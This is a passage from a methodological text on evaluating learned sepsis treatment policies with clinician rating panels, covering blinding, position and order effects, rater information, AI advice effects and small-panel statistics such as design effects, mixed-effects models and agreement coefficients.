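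Even when recommendations share an identical layout, their content can reveal their source. Cao, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking large language models against human experts in rehabilitation medicine*, put experts' plans into a standard structure and showed them with plans from five language models, in a new random order for each rater and case. But the experts' plans scored higher for their use of traditional Chinese medicine, at 2.31 against 1.77 for the best model. Raters in China could have used this difference to identify the human plan.

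A treatment policy's recommendation is only a few numbers, but these can also reveal its source. In the AI Clinician example from the previous section, the policy recommended 848 mL of fluid, whereas a doctor would probably order a round number. An algorithm may combine treatments in ways clinicians rarely do, such as giving a high vasopressor dose and no fluid to a patient who has had almost no fluid so far. It may also double a dose and halve it an hour later, because it chooses each step separately.

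Researchers can give both recommendations the same format by converting them to the same units and rounding them to doses a clinician might order. Here is an invented pair, rounded to the nearest 0.05 micrograms per kg per minute and the nearest 250 mL.

| | Original | What the rater sees |
|---|---|---|
| Learned policy | Norepinephrine 0.183 micrograms/kg/min; fluid 461 mL over 4 hours | Norepinephrine 0.20 micrograms/kg/min; fluid 500 mL over 4 hours |
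| Recorded treatment | Norepinephrine 0.1 micrograms/kg/min; 250 mL bolus | Norepinephrine 0.10 micrograms/kg/min; fluid 250 mL over 4 hours |

Rounding changes what the panel is judging, because raters can no longer tell whether the patient received a fast bolus or a slow drip, which are different treatments. It can also remove a small disagreement or exaggerate it, as when vasopressor doses of 0.12 and 0.13 become 0.10 and 0.15. Researchers should therefore round before they select cases by disagreement, and use the same rounding if they later deploy the policy.

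If the patient was already on 0.10, the rater will still notice that one option doubles the dose. Researchers shouldn't alter the recommendation to hide this, because the abrupt change may be what is wrong with the policy.

A similar problem arises if one policy always recommends the more aggressive treatment. After a dozen cases, a rater may notice that the higher dose always comes from the same source and start voting for or against that source instead of judging each patient. Researchers can mix in extra pairs in which the more aggressive option comes from another source, and leave these pairs out of the results. They should also report how often raters chose the higher dose, since a policy could win only because the raters prefer aggressive treatment.

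### Testing whether the blinding worked

Researchers can test the blinding by asking raters to guess the source of each recommendation. They should ask after all the ratings are finished, so that guessing doesn't influence the ratings.

Suppose a rater sees 40 pairs again and correctly identifies the learned policy's recommendation in 27. Random guessing would get 20 right on average, and would differ from 20 by seven or more in either direction only about 4% of the time, so something in the pairs probably revealed the source. The next step is to compare the guesses with the rater's earlier preferences.

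| | Guessed correctly (27 pairs) | Guessed wrongly (13 pairs) |
|---|---|---|
| Rater A preferred the policy | 14 (52%) | 7 (54%) |
| Rater B preferred the policy | 8 (30%) | 11 (85%) |

Rater A preferred the policy's recommendation about equally often whether or not they thought it came from the algorithm, so there is little sign that the leak affected their ratings. Rater B usually preferred the option they thought did not come from the algorithm. This could be a bias against algorithms, but rater B might instead have judged the treatments fairly and then assumed that the one they considered worse came from the algorithm.

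In *Artificial intelligence vs. human expert*, Franke Föyen, Zapel and colleagues (2025) asked 43 mental health clinicians to compare answers by GPT-4 and by experts to questions from newspaper readers. The clinicians guessed the source correctly 45% of the time, close to chance, but 94% of the time they preferred the answer they believed an expert had written. Franke Föyen and colleagues interpret this as a bias towards experts. The same pattern would appear if clinicians liked an answer first and then credited it to an expert. The results can't separate these explanations because the questionnaire asked for guesses alongside the ratings. Asking raters why they made each guess would help. "The dose was oddly precise" suggests that the recommendation gave away its source, whereas "it was bad treatment" suggests that the rater guessed from its quality.

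Blinding failed almost completely in *Human vs. artificial intelligence* (Krichevsky, Engeli and colleagues, 2025). Three raters compared ChatGPT's answers to 70 questions about medicines with physicians' answers, and identified ChatGPT's at least 98.6% of the time. The researchers had removed sentences in which the chatbot identified itself, but its answers had a median of 186 words, compared with 77 for the physicians'. The raters preferred the physicians' answers at least 97% of the time. Their preference may have been justified, since they found factual errors in between a third and just over half of the chatbot's answers, but knowing the source may also have strengthened it.

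A rater who scores far below chance may also be able to tell the two sources apart but have them the wrong way round, perhaps because they expect AI to write worse plans than it does. Jonathan and colleagues told their three raters, after the rating was finished, that AI had written some of the plans, and asked them to pick out GPT-5's in 18 pairs. The raters were right in only 17 of 54 attempts, and one was right just once in 18.

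A simpler explanation may be the order of the plans. Jonathan and colleagues always put GPT-5's plan at the top of the screen, so a rater who tended to choose the lower plan would have been wrong nearly every time without noticing any difference between the plans. The other two raters together were right in 16 of 36 attempts, which is consistent with chance. But 18 pairs per rater is a weak test. A rater would need at least 14 correct answers to do significantly better than chance, and someone who could identify the source 65% of the time would reach 14 only about one time in five.

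### Left, right and the order of cases

A preference for one position can also distort treatment ratings. If a rater picks the option on the left 60% of the time regardless of merit, then over 100 pairs the learned policy can expect to win 60 if the researchers always put its recommendation on the left, and 40 if they always put it on the right.

| Position of the learned policy | Times the rater chooses it | Score |
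|---|---|---|
| Always on the left | 60 of 100 | 60% |
| Always on the right | 40 of 100 | 40% |
| On each side in half the pairs | 30 of 50 on the left, 20 of 50 on the right | 50% |

If the policy's recommendation were always on the left, a rater who always picked the left option would give it a higher score than the Delphic policy's 58% without judging the treatments. Pace and colleagues put the options in random order, so this habit doesn't explain their result.

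Most raters will have real opinions as well as habits. The earlier formula for a forced choice can include both if we add a term b for the rater's habit:

$$P(A)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(u_A-u_B+b)}}$$

Here b is positive when treatment A is on the left and negative when on the right. For a rater who picks the left option 60% of the time when the treatments are equally good, b is ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.41. If this rater would choose the learned policy 55% of the time without this preference for the left, they will choose it 65% of the time when it is on the left and 45% when it is on the right. Showing the policy on each side equally often brings the average back to about 55%.

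Balancing the sides works less well when a rater has a strong habit of picking one side. If the rater picks the left option 90% of the time when the treatments are equal, they will choose the policy they prefer 92% of the time when it is on the left and 12% when it is on the right, an average of only 52%. Balancing still stops the habit from creating a false winner, but the habit hides most of the rater's real preference.

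Assigning sides by a coin toss for each pair may leave them unbalanced in a small panel. With ten pairs, there is an 11% chance that one policy will be on the same side at least eight times. A better method is to put each policy on the left in exactly half of a rater's pairs, chosen at random.

The order of the cases can also affect ratings. Raters may get tired, become stricter with practice, or think a patient in moderate shock looks fairly well after seeing three who are close to death. If every rater sees the cases in the same order, these effects will fall on the same cases and may look like genuine agreement. Popescu and colleagues gave both reviewers the same shuffled packets, so order could have influenced both in the same way. Giving each rater a separate random order, as Gaube and colleagues did with X-rays in 2021, spreads the effects across cases.

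If a panel compares several conditions, such as different amounts of information about the patient, each rater should see every condition equally often and in mixed order. If one condition always came last, raters would be more tired when they judged it. Raters shouldn't see the same patient in two conditions, because they may remember their first answer. In the study of 86 intensive care doctors, each doctor worked under all four conditions but saw different patients in each. Researchers can then rotate the patients between conditions from one rater to the next, so that no condition gets all the easy cases.

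Finally, researchers can repeat some pairs later in the session with the sides swapped. A rater with a firm opinion should choose the same treatment both times, and therefore opposite sides. A rater who ignores the treatments and picks the left 60% of the time will choose the same treatment twice in only 48% of repeated pairs. With eight repeated pairs, that rater has only about a 3% chance of being consistent in seven or more, so the repeats can help identify raters who aren't judging the treatments. They are less useful for finding a mild preference for one side, which is easier to detect from the share of left choices across all of a rater's pairs.

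Eight repeated pairs in a session of 40 take up a fifth of the rater's time. They work only if the rater doesn't recognise the patient, so researchers should space them well apart. They should also count only the first answer to each repeated pair towards the preference score.

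## Varying what the raters are told about the patient

Even when raters don't know where a recommendation came from, their answers depend on what the case description includes about the patient. Raters who see only the policy's inputs can judge whether a treatment is sensible given those inputs, but if they also know the patient's diagnosis, age or weight, they can judge whether it suits that particular patient. This extra information can reverse which of two recommendations they prefer.

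### How one fact can reverse a preference

The sepsis simulator that Pace and colleagues used comes from Oberst and Sontag (2019), in *Counterfactual Off-Policy Evaluation with Gumbel-Max Structural Causal Models*. A fifth of its patients have diabetes, which changes the effect of vasopressors but of no other treatment. Suppose a policy without access to diabetes status recommends a vasopressor for a patient with low blood pressure, and the comparator recommends more fluid. The table gives invented chances that the patient will be stable four hours later.

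| Patient | Vasopressor | More fluid |
|---|---|---|
| No diabetes | 80% | 70% |
| Diabetes | 40% | 65% |
| Unknown, with a 20% chance of diabetes | 72% | 69% |

The right choice depends on what the rater knows. A rater who doesn't know whether the patient has diabetes should choose the vasopressor, but one who knows that the patient has it should choose fluid by a wide margin.

If s is the chart, z is the missing fact and Δ is the advantage of the vasopressor over fluid, the first rater is estimating

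$$\Delta(s)=\sum_z P(z\mid s)\,\Delta(s,z)$$

Here the vasopressor's average advantage is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 25, or 3 percentage points. Raters have to assume a probability of diabetes unless the researchers supply one. The advantage disappears if they assume a probability above about 29%, so a rater from a hospital where a third of patients have diabetes might choose fluid after reading the same chart.

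Oberst and Sontag suggest giving reviewers facts that the policy lacks. Their method estimates how each recorded patient would have fared under the learned policy and selects the patients whose estimated outcomes differ most from their actual ones. Clinicians then review those patients, with the full medical chart if possible. In a sepsis experiment, Oberst and Sontag withheld diabetes status and glucose from the learned policy. Their method exposed dangerous assumptions even though off-policy evaluation was too optimistic. A reviewer with only the policy's inputs could not have traced a bad outcome to diabetes.

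### A two-by-two design

To separate the effect of the policy's information from that of the rater's, researchers can vary each independently.

| | Rater doesn't know the fact | Rater knows the fact |
|---|---|---|
| **Policy learned without the fact** | Is the treatment sensible given the policy's inputs? | Does the missing fact lead to the wrong treatment for this patient? |
| **Policy learned with the fact** | Do raters mark down a treatment because they can't see the reason for it? | Is the treatment right for this patient when both have the fact? |

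The top right cell matters most for safety, because bedside clinicians usually know things that the records leave out. The bottom left cell shows that a panel can misjudge a policy badly when its raters have less information than the policy. In the diabetes example, a policy that uses diabetes status would recommend fluid for diabetic patients, and one that doesn't would recommend a vasopressor for everyone. The two would disagree only about diabetic patients. Raters who didn't know about the diabetes would choose the vasopressor every time and give the better policy a score of 0%, while raters who knew would give it 100%.

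The recommendations are the same across each row, so any systematic difference in scores within a row comes from what the raters know. When the policy changes within a column, other things can easily change too. Retraining a policy alters the cases on which it disagrees with the comparator, and researchers may also retrain the comparator. They can avoid both problems by keeping one comparator and choosing cases where both versions of the learned policy differ from it.

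Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, ran a related two-by-two experiment in which 227 radiologists read chest X-rays with or without AI predictions, and with or without the patient's clinical history. The researchers scored the readings against the combined opinion of five experienced chest radiologists. The history improved the readings. The AI predictions did not improve them on average, although the predictions were more accurate than 78% of the radiologists.

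In one version of the experiment, each radiologist worked under all four conditions but never saw the same patient twice. In another, each radiologist read every patient's case under all four conditions, with at least two weeks between readings. The second version suits a small panel because the rater and patient stay the same across conditions, but it works only if raters have forgotten their earlier answers.

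### Why preferences reversed in the Delphic study

The Delphic panel tested only two of the four combinations of policy and rater information, because any variables withheld from the policies were also withheld from the case descriptions. The clinicians' preference for the Delphic policy over cloning fell from 58% with no context to under half with full context. The drop could have occurred because the Delphic policy changed, cloning changed, the two disagreed about different patients, or the clinicians knew more.

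If the Delphic policy's advantage shrinks as confounding weakens, that could explain a fall in the panel's score towards 50%, but not below it, which would require the clinicians to judge the policy worse than cloning. The evidence for a shrinking advantage is also mixed. The policy's lead in the simulator grew as confounding became stronger. But in the hospital records, its estimated lead over cloning was almost as large with nothing hidden (2.2 points) as with all 14 variables hidden (2.6 points). When Pace and colleagues hid one variable at a time, the lead was 1.8 points for age, the strongest confounder, and 3.2 points for intoxication, the weakest.

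Clinicians may instead favour familiar practice once they know enough about the patient to apply it. Pace and colleagues suggest something like this when they describe cloning as "closer to expected clinical practice". A doctor who learns that a patient is 80 and has just had surgery can think of the usual treatment for such patients, which is what cloning imitates. That treatment may well be the best one, so clinicians who favour it aren't necessarily wrong.

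Clinicians may also have filled the gaps in the case descriptions with their own assumptions. One of the six said that without facts such as age and medical background, "I would probably be more conservative with my treatment". Clinicians without context may therefore have preferred the Delphic policy's lighter treatment of severely ill patients out of caution, and lost that preference once they knew more about the patient. At the bedside they would have known the patient's age and had less reason for caution.

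Evidence from another setting suggests that missing facts affect ratings. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) analysed 60,896 judgements by 186 physicians on whether chatbots' answers to health questions met set criteria. Physicians disagreed in 28.0% of cases where context was missing or the question was ambiguous, compared with 13.2% where there was no such uncertainty and 13.4% where the information was complete but the medicine itself was uncertain. However, the missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement, and greater disagreement alone would push a preference score towards 50%. Missing facts would give one policy a lead only if raters' assumptions leaned the same way, as they would if the gaps made most clinicians cautious.

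Finally, the reversal may be due to chance. If each percentage is based on 27 ratings, as estimated earlier, 58% is about 16 votes, and three fewer would put the score below half. If clinicians had no preference in either condition, they would still give the Delphic policy at least 16 votes in the first and at most 13 in the second about one time in nine. This calculation assumes independent ratings, but several clinicians probably rated the same few patients, which makes a chance reversal more likely.

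The two missing cells would help to tell these explanations apart. The table shows what each predicts for the Delphic policy's score against cloning.

| Explanation | Policies learned without the context, raters have it | Policies learned with the context, raters don't have it |
|---|---|---|
| The policy's advantage shrinks | Above 50% | About 50% or lower |
| Raters favour familiar practice once they have the facts | Below 50% | Above 50% |
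| Raters fill gaps with cautious assumptions | Below 50% | Above 50%, if the policy's treatment is lighter |
| Chance | No consistent pattern | No consistent pattern |

The most informative experiment would be to show clinicians all 14 variables while using the policies trained without those variables. If clinicians still preferred the Delphic policy, the reversal probably came from the change in the policies. If they preferred cloning, it probably came from what the clinicians knew. Researchers would also need to repeat the original two conditions with more patients to check that the reversal is real.

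Researchers could separate familiarity from caution by counting how often raters chose the lighter treatment. Cautious raters without context should choose it even when the cloned policy recommends it. Pace and colleagues could check this with the ratings they already have.

The same missing cell would also be a better test of the Delphic method. The method is designed to handle facts missing from the records, but the clinicians who gave it 58% didn't have those facts either. They could judge whether its caution seemed reasonable, but not whether the treatment suited a patient of that age with that diagnosis.

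### Showing predictions, explanations and uncertainty

Researchers can also show raters a model's output, such as a predicted outcome or the reason for a recommendation. In *Intelligent Reasoning Cues*, Sivaraman, Tong and colleagues (2026) studied how this affects doctors' thinking. They asked 25 physicians in specialist training to think aloud while treating four complex sepsis patients, three of them with the help of different AI displays. Only five or six physicians saw each display for a given patient, so the findings are suggestive at best.

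Mentioning a treatment made physicians more likely to consider it. For one patient, 12 of the 19 physicians whose display mentioned diuretics, which remove excess fluid, considered giving them, and nine did. Only one of the six physicians without a display considered diuretics. A preference panel has the same problem, because it shows raters two treatments when they may not have thought of either.

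Physicians sometimes based their choice on predicted outcomes, as when one compared two plans and chose the one with lower predicted mortality. If raters do this, their preferences partly repeat the model's estimate, which may share the errors of the policy under test. Other physicians rejected predictions they couldn't explain. When a display showed no difference in mortality between treatments, some felt free to follow their usual practice, which in a panel would tend to favour behaviour cloning.

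Raters may also count the same evidence twice. Agarwal and colleagues found that radiologists treated the AI's prediction and their own reading as independent, although both came partly from the same X-ray. Suppose a rater starts at even odds that a patient needs a vasopressor and moves to 3 to 1 after reading the chart. A model using only that chart also gives odds of 3 to 1. If the rater treats the two as separate evidence, they will arrive at 9 to 1, even though the model may have added no information.

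An explanation can move physicians away from the model's preferred plan. For another of the sepsis patients, that plan was to give no fluid, and a display listed a history of heart valve disease, which would be a reason to limit fluid, as an unusual feature. But the case description also included a recent heart scan that showed no significant valve disease. Four of the five physicians who saw the display looked into the contradiction and concluded that the patient could tolerate more fluid. None of the six physicians without AI help gave more than a litre.

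Telling raters what other doctors chose is especially risky when the comparator is a policy cloned from doctors' decisions. Several physicians abandoned a plan after seeing that few others had chosen it for similar patients. A label such as "given to 70% of similar patients" would favour the cloned policy and probably reveal which option came from it.

Displays of uncertainty affected what physicians wanted to do next. A moderate risk score led some to give a small amount of fluid and watch the response, which a panel that offers only two fixed doses can't record. Agarwal and colleagues found that very confident AI predictions improved radiologists' readings, but uncertain ones made them worse.

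### How advice affects treatment decisions

*Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (Sivaraman, Levin and colleagues, October 2026) is a larger study that tested whether AI advice improves sepsis decisions. The researchers gave 228 US critical care physicians four to six complex cases each, with details such as physical examinations and scans. For each case, physicians chose among 14 to 16 combinations of fluids, diuretics and vasopressors. The researchers randomly assigned each physician to one type of advice and withheld that advice for one of the physician's cases. Five sepsis experts had already rated every treatment without seeing any AI output, and the researchers counted the highest-rated treatments for each case as optimal.

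| Advice | Physicians chose an optimal treatment | Expected if they had always followed the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47.1% | Not applicable |
| One recommended treatment | 56.3% | 31.8% |
| Two or three options to consider | 47.9% | 31.2% |
| One to three options to avoid | 42.9% | 43.2% |

Physicians given a single recommendation did significantly better than those told which options to avoid. The preregistered analysis, which used the full seven-point ratings, found a smaller difference that was only just significant. No type of advice made a significant difference compared with no advice, although the single recommendation came close.

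The recommendation affected physicians even when it was poor. They chose the recommended treatment 26.8% of the time, compared with 8.0% for unaided physicians, and the researchers found no significant difference in this shift between good and poor advice. But many physicians adapted the advice, for example by accepting the fluid plan and changing the vasopressor. Treatments one step away from a poor recommendation were optimal far more often than those further away. Adapting poor advice slightly can only help when a good treatment is close to the recommended one, and six cases are too few to show how often that is true. The researchers also added this analysis after collecting the data.

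The safest approach for a validation panel is to follow the procedure used with the five experts and collect ratings before showing raters any model output. Researchers should also let raters write in an adjusted treatment, since a response such as "the same fluid but less vasopressor" gives more information about a policy than a vote for or against it.

To learn what happens when doctors use the policy as advice, researchers need a separate experiment in which doctors make the final decision, because a panel that rates only the recommendations can't measure the effect of doctors changing them. In this study, always following the single recommendation would have produced an optimal choice in 31.8% of cases, while doctors who could change it chose optimally in 56.3%.

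## Analysing ratings from a small panel

After the clinicians finish rating, researchers need to know how far to trust the percentage of ratings that favour the learned policy. Suppose six clinicians each judge the same 20 pairs of recommendations and prefer the learned policy's to the comparator's in 78 of the 120 ratings, or 65%. The table gives invented results for each clinician.

| Clinician | A | B | C | D | E | F | All |
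|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Times they chose the policy | 19 | 16 | 13 | 13 | 12 | 5 | 78 |
| Out of | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 120 |

The simplest analysis treats the 120 ratings as independent, like coin tosses. The standard error, which measures how much the percentage would typically vary between panels of this size, is √(0.65 × 0.35 / 120), or about 4.4 percentage points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors either side of 65%, from about 56% to 74%. If clinicians had no preference, a result this far from 50% in either direction would occur in only about one panel in 1,000 (p = 0.001), so they appear to clearly prefer the policy.

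But the ratings aren't independent, because some clinicians favour the policy much more than others do. If the researchers had happened to recruit another clinician who rated like F instead of A, the policy would have won 64 ratings, or 53%.

### Correlation within raters

The correlation within raters, ρ, measures how much more alike two ratings are when they come from the same clinician. If ρ is 0, they are no more alike than ratings from different clinicians. If ρ is 1, each clinician would choose the same policy every time, so one rating from each would be as informative as 20. The counts in the table give a ρ of about 0.2.

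The *design effect* is the factor by which this correlation increases the variance, which is the square of the standard error. For m ratings per clinician it is

$$1+(m-1)\rho = 1+19\times 0.2 = 4.8$$

Dividing 120 by 4.8 gives an effective sample size of 25 ratings. The 95% interval then runs from roughly 46% to 84%, which includes 50%.

Asking the same six clinicians to judge more pairs would barely help. If each judged 100 pairs, their 600 ratings would carry about as much information as 29 independent ones, and more pairs could never bring the total above 30 (6 / 0.2). *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) gives a formula that implies the same limit of 1/ρ effective ratings for each group of ratings with correlation ρ. Lee mainly studied votes from a public website where people compare chatbots. Correlation between votes on the same prompt made almost no difference there,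 because nearly every prompt appeared only once for each pair of chatbots. Correlation matters more in a clinical panel, where a few people each give many ratings.

Even the interval of 46% to 84% is too narrow. The multiplier of 1.96 assumes that researchers know how much clinicians vary, but six clinicians provide only a rough estimate. The usual correction raises the multiplier to 2.57 and widens the interval to about 40% to 90%. For simplicity, the other intervals below use 1.96 or its equivalent, so they are also somewhat too narrow for a panel this small.

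Researchers can also leave out one clinician at a time and recalculate the policy's win rate. Without F, the policy wins 73% of the ratings, and without A it wins 59%. Researchers should report figures like these so that readers can see how much the result depends on one person.

### A test that counts clinicians

The sign test avoids estimating a correlation by counting each clinician once, for whichever policy they chose more often. If clinicians were equally likely to lean either way, the probability that all six would lean the same way would be 2 × (1/2)⁶, or 0.031, and the probability that at least five would do so would be 14/64, or 0.22. In the invented data, five of the six leaned towards the policy, so the two-sided p-value is 0.22 instead of 0.001.

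A panel of six must be unanimous to reach significance at the usual threshold of 0.05. A panel of five can't reach it, because even a unanimous result has a p-value of 0.0625. If one clinician on a panel of six splits 10 to 10, that clinician drops out of the test, and the remaining five are too few to reach significance.

The sign test is crude because it gives D's 13 choices the same weight as A's 19. Its result also generalises only to other clinicians judging the same 20 pairs. If those pairs happened to suit the policy, all six clinicians might favour it for that reason alone.

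### New clinicians and new patients

Because the clinicians judged the same pairs, their ratings of any one pair are also correlated. If the policy recommends something plainly wrong for one patient, most of them will reject it. Let ρ_r be the correlation within raters and ρ_c the correlation within cases. With I raters and J cases, the variance of the preference rate p is approximately

$$p(1-p)\left[\frac{\rho_r}{I}+\frac{\rho_c}{J}+\frac{1-\rho_r-\rho_c}{IJ}\right]$$

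Adding raters does not change the middle term, and adding cases does not change the first. With ρ_r at 0.2 and ρ_c at 0.1, the 120 ratings carry about as much information as 23 independent ratings.

That calculation suits a claim about new clinicians treating new patients. Researchers can omit the ρ_r term if they want to generalise only to new patients, because the clinicians stay the same, or the ρ_c term if they want to generalise only to new clinicians.

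| Claim about the 65% preference | 95% interval |
|---|---|
| These six clinicians, new patients | 55% to 75% |
| New clinicians, these 20 patients | 46% to 84% |
| New clinicians, new patients | 45% to 85% |

The data support only the claim that these six clinicians, taken together, prefer the policy. A hospital would usually want to know whether clinicians in general prefer it.

Radiology researchers have dealt with this problem for decades, because they often ask a few radiologists to read many scans made with two imaging methods. Hillis and Schartz (2018), in *Multireader sample size program for diagnostic studies*, used data from five radiologists and 114 patients to plan a similar study with an 80% chance of detecting a set difference in accuracy. With five radiologists, the study would need 213 patients for a claim about new radiologists and new patients, 166 for a claim about new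 radiologists only, and 126 for a claim about new patients only. Hillis and Schartz recommend at least four readers for the broadest claim, and want researchers to say which populations their results apply to.

Many studies leave readers to work out whether their uncertainty intervals account for the choice of clinicians. Bentley, Belli and colleagues (2026), in *AI Chatbot Suicide Risk Detection and Response*, had six clinicians rate the safety of chatbots in 90 simulated conversations, with three clinicians per conversation. They calculated intervals for agreement by resampling the conversations but not the clinicians, so the intervals don't reflect how agreement might vary with a different set of clinicians.

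The Delphic panel is harder to assess because Pace and colleagues didn't publish the counts. If the 58% preference came from six clinicians judging four or five patients, as estimated earlier, and the correlations were 0.2 and 0.1, the interval would run from about 30% to 86%.

### Mixed-effects models

A mixed-effects logistic model estimates the preference and both kinds of variation together. If p_ij is the probability that clinician i chooses the policy on case j, the model is

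$$\ln\frac{p_{ij}}{1-p_{ij}}=\beta+a_i+c_j$$

The left side is the log odds, which is 0 when the probability is 50%. β is the overall preference for the policy, a_i is clinician i's own leaning, and c_j reflects how well the policy's recommendation suits case j. The model treats a_i and c_j as random draws from separate normal distributions centred on zero, and estimates the spread of each.

Suppose β is 0.7 and the leanings have a standard deviation of 0.9. On a typical case, a typical clinician chooses the policy 67% of the time. A clinician whose leaning is one standard deviation higher chooses it 83% of the time, and one whose leaning is one standard deviation lower, 45%. Researchers can add terms for other influences, such as which side of the screen the policy's option was on or how much the clinician knew about the patient.

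*Does Reasoning Improve Psychological Depth in Large Language Models?* (2026) used this model on data much like the invented set, although the raters were students judging short stories. Seven readers compared 20 pairs of stories by the language models GPT-5 and GPT-4o, and preferred GPT-5's story in 62.9% of the 140 ratings. The interval would be about 55% to 71% if the ratings were independent, but the mixed-effects model gave 45.7% to 80.8%.

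The researchers also tried a bootstrap, which repeatedly draws a new sample from the data and recalculates the result. When they resampled only the pairs, GPT-5 came out ahead essentially every time. On its own, this result would have greatly overstated the evidence because it left out the differences between readers, the main source of uncertainty.

A mixed-effects model can't make up for a shortage of raters. With six clinicians, the estimate of how much their preferences differ is very uncertain. In six of the 18 mixed-effects models fitted to the story ratings, the estimated variation between pairs was exactly zero. This is more likely to result from sparse data than from one of the compared models having the same chance of being preferred in every pair.

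The model also assumes that ratings within every group are correlated to the same degree. *Statistical Methods for Multiple Language Model Comparison on a Shared Evaluation* (2026) suggests comparing its results with clustered standard errors, which estimate the correlation from the data without this assumption. They are a useful check on a large panel but unreliable with six clinicians. If researchers sampled some cases more heavily than others, either method should use the case weights described earlier.

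### Comparing several policies

The Bradley–Terry model places several policies on one scale by giving each a strength θ, which replaces the total reward in the formula Tan and colleagues used to learn from pairs. Only differences in strength matter, so researchers can set one policy's strength to zero. With behaviour cloning at zero, the Delphic policy has a strength of 0.32 and CQL has −0.36. This difference of 0.68 gives the earlier estimate that clinicians would prefer the Delphic policy to CQL about two-thirds of the time.

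This indirect comparison is much less precise than a direct one because it combines the errors of two results. If each result came from 27 independent ratings, the interval for the two-thirds figure would run from about 40% to 85%. If the clinicians had used the same 54 ratings to choose directly between the Delphic policy and CQL, the interval would have been about 53% to 78%. When preferences are close to even, an indirect comparison needs about four times as many ratings for the same precision, because each half of the comparison gets only half the ratings, which doubles its variance, and subtracting one result from the other doubles the variance again.

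The model also assumes that a policy has the same strength whichever policy it is compared with. Selecting cases where the policies disagree can violate this assumption, because each pair of policies disagrees about different patients. Clinicians might also prefer A to B, B to C and C to A, which no set of strengths can represent. Researchers can check for both problems by including some direct comparisons and seeing whether the results match the model's predictions.

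### Ties

Suppose the six clinicians could have declared a tie, and did so 40 times, while choosing the policy 52 times and the comparator 28 times. Researchers could count the ties in any of the ways that changed CLARITY's score, or they could fit an ordered model, which uses all three counts. The model assumes that a clinician declares a tie when the perceived difference is smaller than some threshold τ. If η is the average perceived difference in favour of the policy, then

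$$P(\text{policy})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\tau-\eta}},\qquad P(\text{comparator})=\frac{1}{1+e^{\tau+\eta}}$$

and the remaining probability is a tie. The invented counts give η = 0.46 and τ = 0.73. A high threshold means that clinicians need to see a large difference before they choose. Lee treats dropping ties as the best case for detecting a preference, and found that other ways of counting them produced smaller margins and increased the number of ratings needed.

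### Several information conditions

Pace and colleagues compared two learned policies with cloning under five information conditions, for ten comparisons in total. If there were no real preferences and the ten tests were independent, the chance of at least one p-value below 0.05 would be 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or 40%. The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides the threshold by the number of tests, so each test would need a p-value below 0.005. A sign test with six clinicians can't reach that even if they all agree, because a unanimous panel would need at least nine members.

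It is better to choose one main comparison in advance and treat the others as exploratory. If the main question is whether information changes clinicians' preferences, researchers should test the change itself, for example by adding a term for the condition to a mixed-effects model and calculating its interval. A significant preference in one condition and a non-significant one in another doesn't establish a change, because the two results may hardly differ. It helps if the same clinicians judge cases in every condition, because each clinician's general leaning towards the policy then largely cancels out. A change is still harder to detect than a single preference. In the story study, the smallest reliably detectable difference was about 13 percentage points for one comparison and 18 points between two comparisons. These figures allowed only for correlation within pairs.

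### Showing that two policies are about equal

An interval that includes 50% doesn't show that clinicians like two policies equally. To show that, researchers need a margin like the one Streiffer and colleagues set. They might decide in advance that a preference between 40% and 60% is too small to matter, then check whether the whole interval falls inside that range. They would normally use a 90% interval because it corresponds to a 5% test at each end.

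If a panel with 25 effective ratings splits evenly, the 90% interval is about 34% to 66%, which is too wide to claim equivalence within a margin of 40% to 60%. Even with an even split, the researchers would need about 68 effective ratings for the interval to fit within that margin. They would need more than 200 for an 80% chance of showing equivalence if clinicians really have no preference.

A non-inferiority test uses only the lower limit of the confidence interval. Researchers might want to show that clinicians choose the policy at least 40% of the time. In the invented data, the 95% interval that allows for correlation within raters has a lower limit of 46%, which meets this margin. With the larger multiplier for six clinicians, the lower limit falls to about 40%, right at the margin. A policy that meets the margin could still cause rare but serious harm, because the margin limits only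 how often clinicians prefer the comparator.

### Measuring agreement

Raw agreement is the proportion of pairs of raters who give the same answer, averaged over cases. It can be high by chance when nearly everyone gives the same answer to everything. Fleiss' kappa and Gwet's AC1 both correct for chance with the same formula:

$$\frac{P_a-P_e}{1-P_e}$$

where P_a is the raw agreement and P_e is the agreement expected by chance. They differ in how they calculate P_e. If a proportion π of all answers are "yes" and the rest are "no", then

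$$P_e^{\text{Fleiss}}=\pi^2+(1-\pi)^2,\qquad P_e^{\text{AC1}}=2\pi(1-\pi)$$

Expected agreement is 0.5 for both Fleiss' kappa and AC1 when the answers split evenly. As the answers become more lopsided, it rises towards 1 for Fleiss' kappa and falls towards 0 for AC1. *High Agreement and High Prevalence* notes that expected agreement for AC1 cannot exceed 0.5.

Suppose the six clinicians also say whether each of the policy's 20 recommendations is acceptable, and only four of their 120 answers are "no". The next table compares two ways those four objections could be distributed.

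| | Four different recommendations | All on one recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 93% | 97% |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.03 | 0.59 |
| Gwet's AC1 | 0.93 | 0.97 |

For the first column, unanimous cases have an agreement of 1, and cases with one objection have an agreement of 10/15, since 10 of the 15 pairs of clinicians agree. The average agreement over the 20 cases is (16 + 4 × 10/15) / 20, or 0.933. The expected agreement is 0.936 for Fleiss' kappa and 0.064 for AC1, which gives the values in the table.

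AC1 is high in both columns because the clinicians nearly always answered "yes". Fleiss' kappa is close to zero in the first column because no two clinicians objected to the same recommendation. This leaves open whether clinicians can reliably recognise a bad recommendation, which matters for safety. In the second column, four clinicians objected to the same recommendation, so kappa is much higher while AC1 barely changes. Researchers should report both coefficients and the raw counts.

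The coefficients also diverge in real data. In *Rater Dependence in Emergency Department Catheter-Appropriateness Audits*, three raters made the same 1,170 decisions about whether particular reasons for a catheter applied to a patient. Fleiss' kappa was 0.611 and AC1 was 0.886. Kappa values from 0.61 to 0.80 are commonly labelled "substantial" and higher values "almost perfect". The inventors of these labels admitted that the cut-offs were arbitrary, according to *Homogeneity score test of AC1 statistics and estimation of common AC1*. *Some common statistical methods for assessing rater agreement in radiological studies* advises against applying the labels to AC1.

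The choice of coefficient matters less when preferences split fairly evenly. If the clinicians on the Delphic panel had chosen each option half the time, their 66% raw agreement would give about 0.32 on either coefficient.

### What disagreement means

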